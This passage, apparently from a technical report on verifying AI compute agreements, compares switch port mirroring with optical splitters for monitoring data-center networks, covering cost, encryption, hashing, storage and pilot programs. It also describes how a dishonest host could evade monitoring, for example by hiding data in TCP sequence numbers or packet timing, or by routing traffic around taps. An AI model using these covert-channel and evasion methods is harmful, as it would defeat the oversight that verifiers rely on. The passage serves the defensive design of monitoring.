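Mirroring avoids these problems because the switch copies the traffic after converting the light into bits. It also works on the short copper cables that join some servers to their leaf switches. Its advantage is therefore clearest on the leaf ports that connect to the accelerators, where copper and multimode fiber are most common.

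Neither mirroring nor optical splitting works well inside Google's TPU pods. The fibers carry light in both directions at the same wavelength, which makes splitting difficult. The optical switches redirect light without reading packets, so they can't mirror traffic.

### What would splitters cost?

nacicankaya estimates in April 2026 that taps on the optical levels of the compute fabric would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the whole data center, including the accelerators. The low figure is for links between units of 256 accelerators. Each unit would have 256 links with splitters, and an optical switch would connect one link at a time, chosen at random, to a recorder. The optical switch would cost $10,000 to $15,000 and the recorder's processor $5,000. With the other parts, the total is about $25,000, or 0.2 percent of a unit worth $12 million.

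This setup would record only 0.01 percent of the traffic. The estimate also leaves out the physical security needed to stop the host from routing traffic around the taps, and it treats each link as a single fiber. Many 400-gigabit links spread their data over four fibers in each direction, which nacicankaya lists as an unresolved problem. If the host has to replace multimode equipment in an existing cluster, that would add about 1 percent to the data center's cost. Choosing suitable parts when buying would add only 0.1 percent.

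In the earlier 8,192-accelerator example, giving up four ports on every leaf switch for mirroring would remove 6 percent of the accelerator connections. If the host couldn't add switches to make up for it, the lost capacity would cost more than splitters. But that design copies about 13 percent of the traffic. To match the splitters' 0.01 percent, a leaf switch with 64 accelerators would need to send only about 2.6 gigabits of copies per second at full load, which a spare 10-gigabit port could carry at almost no cost.

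Splitters could also take years to install worldwide. nacicankaya's totals are for 100 million H100-class accelerators, the number Epoch AI expects by 2027. At one optical switch per 256 accelerators, the world would need about 390,000 switches. One market forecast puts production at just over 50,000 per year by 2029, and making them all at that rate would take almost eight years. nacicankaya thinks manufacturers could expand faster if demand grew, but still expects a phased rollout, starting with outside connections, then storage, and finally the AI fabric.

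### Encryption on one link and between endpoints

MACsec (Media Access Control Security) encrypts Ethernet traffic one link at a time. Cisco (2022) explains that a switch decrypts each packet as it arrives and encrypts it again as it leaves, so the packet is readable inside the switch. A splitter on such a link gives the verifier only ciphertext, and the host would have to supply the keys to read it. A mirror can give the verifier readable copies without any keys.

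This works only if the switch copies the packet while it is unencrypted. Nokia's *Mirroring consideration* (2026) says that the company's routers copy packets before the MACsec engine encrypts them, so the copies are in clear text. In *FlexFabric 5945 , Port mirroring and MACsec* (AbdelHakim1, 2020), an HPE employee replies that one of HPE's data-center switches copies departing packets before MACsec processing and arriving packets after it. According to xrdocs' *MACsec on NCS-5500*, Cisco's NCS 5500 routers encrypt and decrypt packets outside the forwarding chip, so the chip handles only unencrypted packets.

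Newer switches built for AI fabrics probably work the same way, since a switch has to read a packet's headers to forward it. A verifier could test a particular switch model by turning on MACsec on a mirrored link and trying to read the copies.

For now, this is a small advantage inside AI clusters. nacicankaya reports that most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks, and that Google, Amazon and AMD, among others, don't encrypt the connections between their accelerators.

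If the sending and receiving machines encrypt the data themselves, the verifier can't read the payload with either mirroring or a splitter. Addresses, packet sizes and timing usually remain visible, so a method like LLMPrism might still recognize a training run. To let the verifier check the contents, the host can usually store the keys and release them after the session. Cankaya and colleagues warn that a host that chooses its own keys could hide messages in them, and suggest that the two parties generate the keys jointly.

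Confidential computing is harder to deal with. It keeps the keys inside the chip so that even the data center's operator can't read customers' data. The host has no keys to hand over, so the parties would probably have to turn off encryption on the monitored links. Nvidia is moving toward this kind of encryption throughout its systems. nacicankaya expects that doing this without slowing the network much will require Nvidia's Rubin chips or a later generation.

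### How can the host protect its secrets?

Mirrored traffic can contain gradients, users' prompts or an entire model. On a storage network, one 400-gigabit mirror port could send a 70-billion-parameter model (140 gigabytes) in less than three seconds.

Because ERSPAN doesn't encrypt the copies, anyone who controls a device on the route can read them. MACsec would encrypt the copies on each cable, but every switch along the route would still decrypt them. A February 2026 white paper on the website of IEEE 802, the Ethernet standards committee, gives mirroring protected traffic to an unsecured port as an example of this risk. Arista added MACsec to its monitoring fabric in 2025 as a trial feature, but it encrypts copies only between the fabric's core switches, not on the way in from the production network or out to the collector. The host would be safer with an encrypted tunnel all the way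 to the collector, or with a short SPAN cable inside a locked room.

Truncation is the simplest way to protect the payload, and a host can trust it more easily with a mirror than with a splitter. With a mirror, the host can set its own switch to copy only the headers, so the copies never contain gradients or prompts. A splitter sends out the whole signal, so the host has to rely on the verifier's recorder to discard the payload. The switch that makes the copy should also truncate it. Arista offers truncation on the switches that gather copies from taps, but by then the whole packet has already left the production switch.

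Headers can also reveal sensitive information. LLMPrism could infer from flow records how a training job divided its work, and a competitor might pay for that information. The host might therefore want to keep the collector on its premises and have it send out only summaries.

If the verifier has to check contents, a device on site can send out only hashes for later challenges, as the secure taps described earlier do. nacicankaya suggests leaving packet headers out of the hash, because hosts rarely keep them and nobody can reproduce a hash without all the original data. If the verifier stored the headers instead, it would need roughly three times the storage.

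Hashing is harder with a mirror because some packet copies may be missing. If the device computes one hash for a message of 100 packets, losing a single copy makes that hash useless. The device could instead hash each packet separately. At 32 bytes for each 4,096-byte payload, the hashes would take up less than 1 percent of the original volume, but the host would have to record how it divided its data into packets.

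Short packets create a different problem, because a verifier could guess their contents by hashing every likely answer to a question and looking for a match. To prevent this, nacicankaya proposes choosing the boundaries of each hashed block so that there are too many possibilities to try. For chatbot replies, that means combining many small packets into one hash, which works only if the mirror loses almost no packets.

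The host can't store all the AI fabric's traffic for later challenges, and repeating a computation may not reproduce exactly the same bits, so the recorder would have to keep the sampled data itself. The recorder could sit in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the verifier supplies and operates while the host controls everything that leaves the room.

The host also has to stop the collector from sending anything back into its network. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier with no way to message its devices can't easily use many of them at once for sabotage. Wireshark's *Juniper Networks mirror encapsulation (Jmirror)* describes a port on Juniper's E Series routers that sends mirrored packets and ignores everything that arrives. A fiber connected only in the outgoing direction would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the router's software.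 In both cases the operator has to enter the receiving device's Ethernet address by hand, because the router can't receive a reply to an address request.

### The outside connection

The connection between a data center and the outside world is the easiest place to use a mirror. The 256 accelerators in nacicankaya's example produce about 0.77 gigabits of replies per second, which would use less than 8 percent of a 10-gigabit mirror port. At the same rate per accelerator, a data center with 200,000 accelerators would send about 600 gigabits per second, which would fit through one 800-gigabit port if all of it crossed the same switch.

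nacicankaya calls this a minimum, because other kinds of traffic may be larger. If the total were 100 times as high, the copies would fill 75 such ports, and mirroring would run into the same limits as on the AI fabric. The verifier should therefore measure the real traffic before it relies on this estimate.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, already mirrors traffic at its internet firewall and several other gateways. *CERN Networking Mirroring and Distribution Setup for Zeek* (Martelli, Stancu and Valsan, 2026) describes how a central Juniper switch gathers the copies and distributes them among servers running Zeek, a program that helps detect intruders. The switch sends both directions of each connection to the same server, so that server can follow the whole exchange. Martelli and colleagues conclude that the system works and can grow until the switch runs out of ports. They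 do not report loss rates, and CERN is monitoring its own network, so this is evidence that the method is practical but not that it would withstand a dishonest host.

The best position for the mirror depends on where the host decrypts its traffic. nacicankaya writes that traffic is typically decrypted before it reaches the data center, so it is often readable at the building's edge. Cankaya and colleagues assume that it arrives encrypted and that a gateway inside the building decrypts it. Practice probably differs between companies. Mirroring helps here because the host can move the capture point to a switch behind the gateway without recabling the production network.

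Verifiers could use these copies to look for stolen or secretly transferred models. Scher and Thiergart suggest joint monitoring of traffic in and out of data centers to reduce the risk that someone moves model weights improperly. Measuring the volume of traffic wouldn't be enough, because in the example with 200,000 accelerators, a 140-gigabyte model is equal to less than two seconds of normal traffic. The verifier would have to re-run a random sample of requests to check that the replies are what the declared model produces.

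A mirror can't remove hidden messages, which is its main weakness at the outside connection. A splitter can't remove them either. Each new TCP connection starts with a 32-bit number that the server picks and that should be hard to predict. If a cluster opened 10,000 connections per second, the host could put encrypted data in those numbers and send out 320 kilobits per second. nacicankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens per second, and calculates that smuggling out 0.01 percent of them would take 160 to 320 kilobits per second. A mirror would record the numbers, but the verifier couldn't distinguish an encrypted message from ordinary random values.

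Cankaya and colleagues' inline device would replace those numbers with random ones that neither party controls alone. It would also change packet timing, which can also carry a hidden message. nacicankaya estimates that the parts would cost $885,000 for a $9.3 billion data center, even with 100 times the estimated traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

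The verifier should therefore treat a mirror at the outside connection as a temporary measure, or as a backup once inline devices are available. A mirror's one lasting advantage is that its failure doesn't interrupt the service. An inline device that fails without a backup cuts off the accelerators behind it. In nacicankaya's example, a unit of 256 accelerators earns $100,000 a day.

### Storage links

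Mirroring could work well on the storage network, because the host can spread out the traffic with little effect on training. Storage traffic comes in bursts, and nacicankaya cites figures from the AI company DeepSeek of about 40 gigabytes per second at the peak and 3 on average. But a late checkpoint doesn't delay training the way a late gradient does. Servers can keep the checkpoint in memory and write it out over the next 100 training steps. With 2-second steps, a 160-gigabyte checkpoint would need only 0.8 gigabytes per second.

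For splitters on storage links, nacicankaya assumes that recorders would need to handle only about 12 percent of the installed capacity if the host avoids running all the links at full speed at once. On a 64-port switch with the same limit, seven mirror ports could carry whole copies of all traffic arriving on the other 57, and some switches allow that many mirror destinations. The host would have to stagger transfers separately on each switch, because a mirror port can't use spare capacity on another switch.

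The verifier could use the copies to detect an undeclared model, but not extra use of a declared one, because a model that is already in memory doesn't have to be loaded again. These copies are among the most sensitive for the host, so hashing them on site matters most here.

Splitters would still give stronger evidence, at a moderate price. nacicankaya puts the cost at 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the data center's total in the main text, but at 0.6 to 0.75 percent in an appendix. The main parts listed in the appendix add up to about $45,000 to $60,000 per $12 million unit, or 0.4 to 0.5 percent, which supports the lower range. If the storage network has no single-mode links, new transceivers would add about $40,000.

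### Sampling between racks

On the AI fabric, splitters and mirrors suit different kinds of sampling. With a splitter on every link and a hidden selector, the verifier can record one link completely for a short time without the host knowing which one. A mirror can also record one port completely, but someone has to change the session on the host's switch, so the host knows which link the verifier is watching.

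Mirroring is better suited than an optical splitter to sampling every port all the time. If the selection is random and the switch's software is genuine, the host can't predict which packets the switch will copy. The samples continuously show which accelerators communicate and roughly how much they send.

That record contains very few complete gradients. nacicankaya argues that even one captured gradient can identify the computation that produced it, because its numbers are practically unique. To make that computation easier to find, the host would label each transfer with the job, the layer of the model and the training step. If the mirror copied one packet in 1,024, the verifier would usually miss a label placed only at the start of a transfer, so the host would have to put the label in every packet.

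A verifier could therefore mirror sampled packets on all the leaf switches and install splitters on some of the fiber links between switches. The verifier would use the splitters to capture complete messages to re-run and to make the random checks on the mirrors. Where servers connect to a leaf switch over copper, the verifier could see traffic that stays within that leaf only through the mirror.

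### Pilots before dedicated hardware exists

Mirroring would let a pilot begin with the host's existing switches, before anyone has built a secure tap. Baker and colleagues caution that many verification technologies still need to be built or stress-tested, and they recommend pilot programs, perhaps through voluntary commitments by companies or work with government AI security institutes. nacicankaya proposes starting with a cluster that only serves a finished model.

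The host could mirror the outside connection of one 256-accelerator unit to a collector in a locked room. The collector would hash the requests and replies, and the verifier would later challenge a random selection. Within a few weeks, the parties could learn how often copies go missing, whether the host can find the data behind each hash, and whether re-running a request gives the same reply. Most of what they learned would also apply to splitters and inline devices, because hashing, challenges and re-runs don't depend on how the copy was made.

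A second pilot could cover a few leaf switches during a real training run. Splitters on two or three of the same links would show how many packets the mirror drops during all-reduces. A host that volunteers has little reason to cheat, so these tests would reveal accidental faults more readily than deliberate ones. The host's engineers should therefore spend part of the pilot trying to hide a training job from the verifier, using the administrator access they would have under a real agreement.
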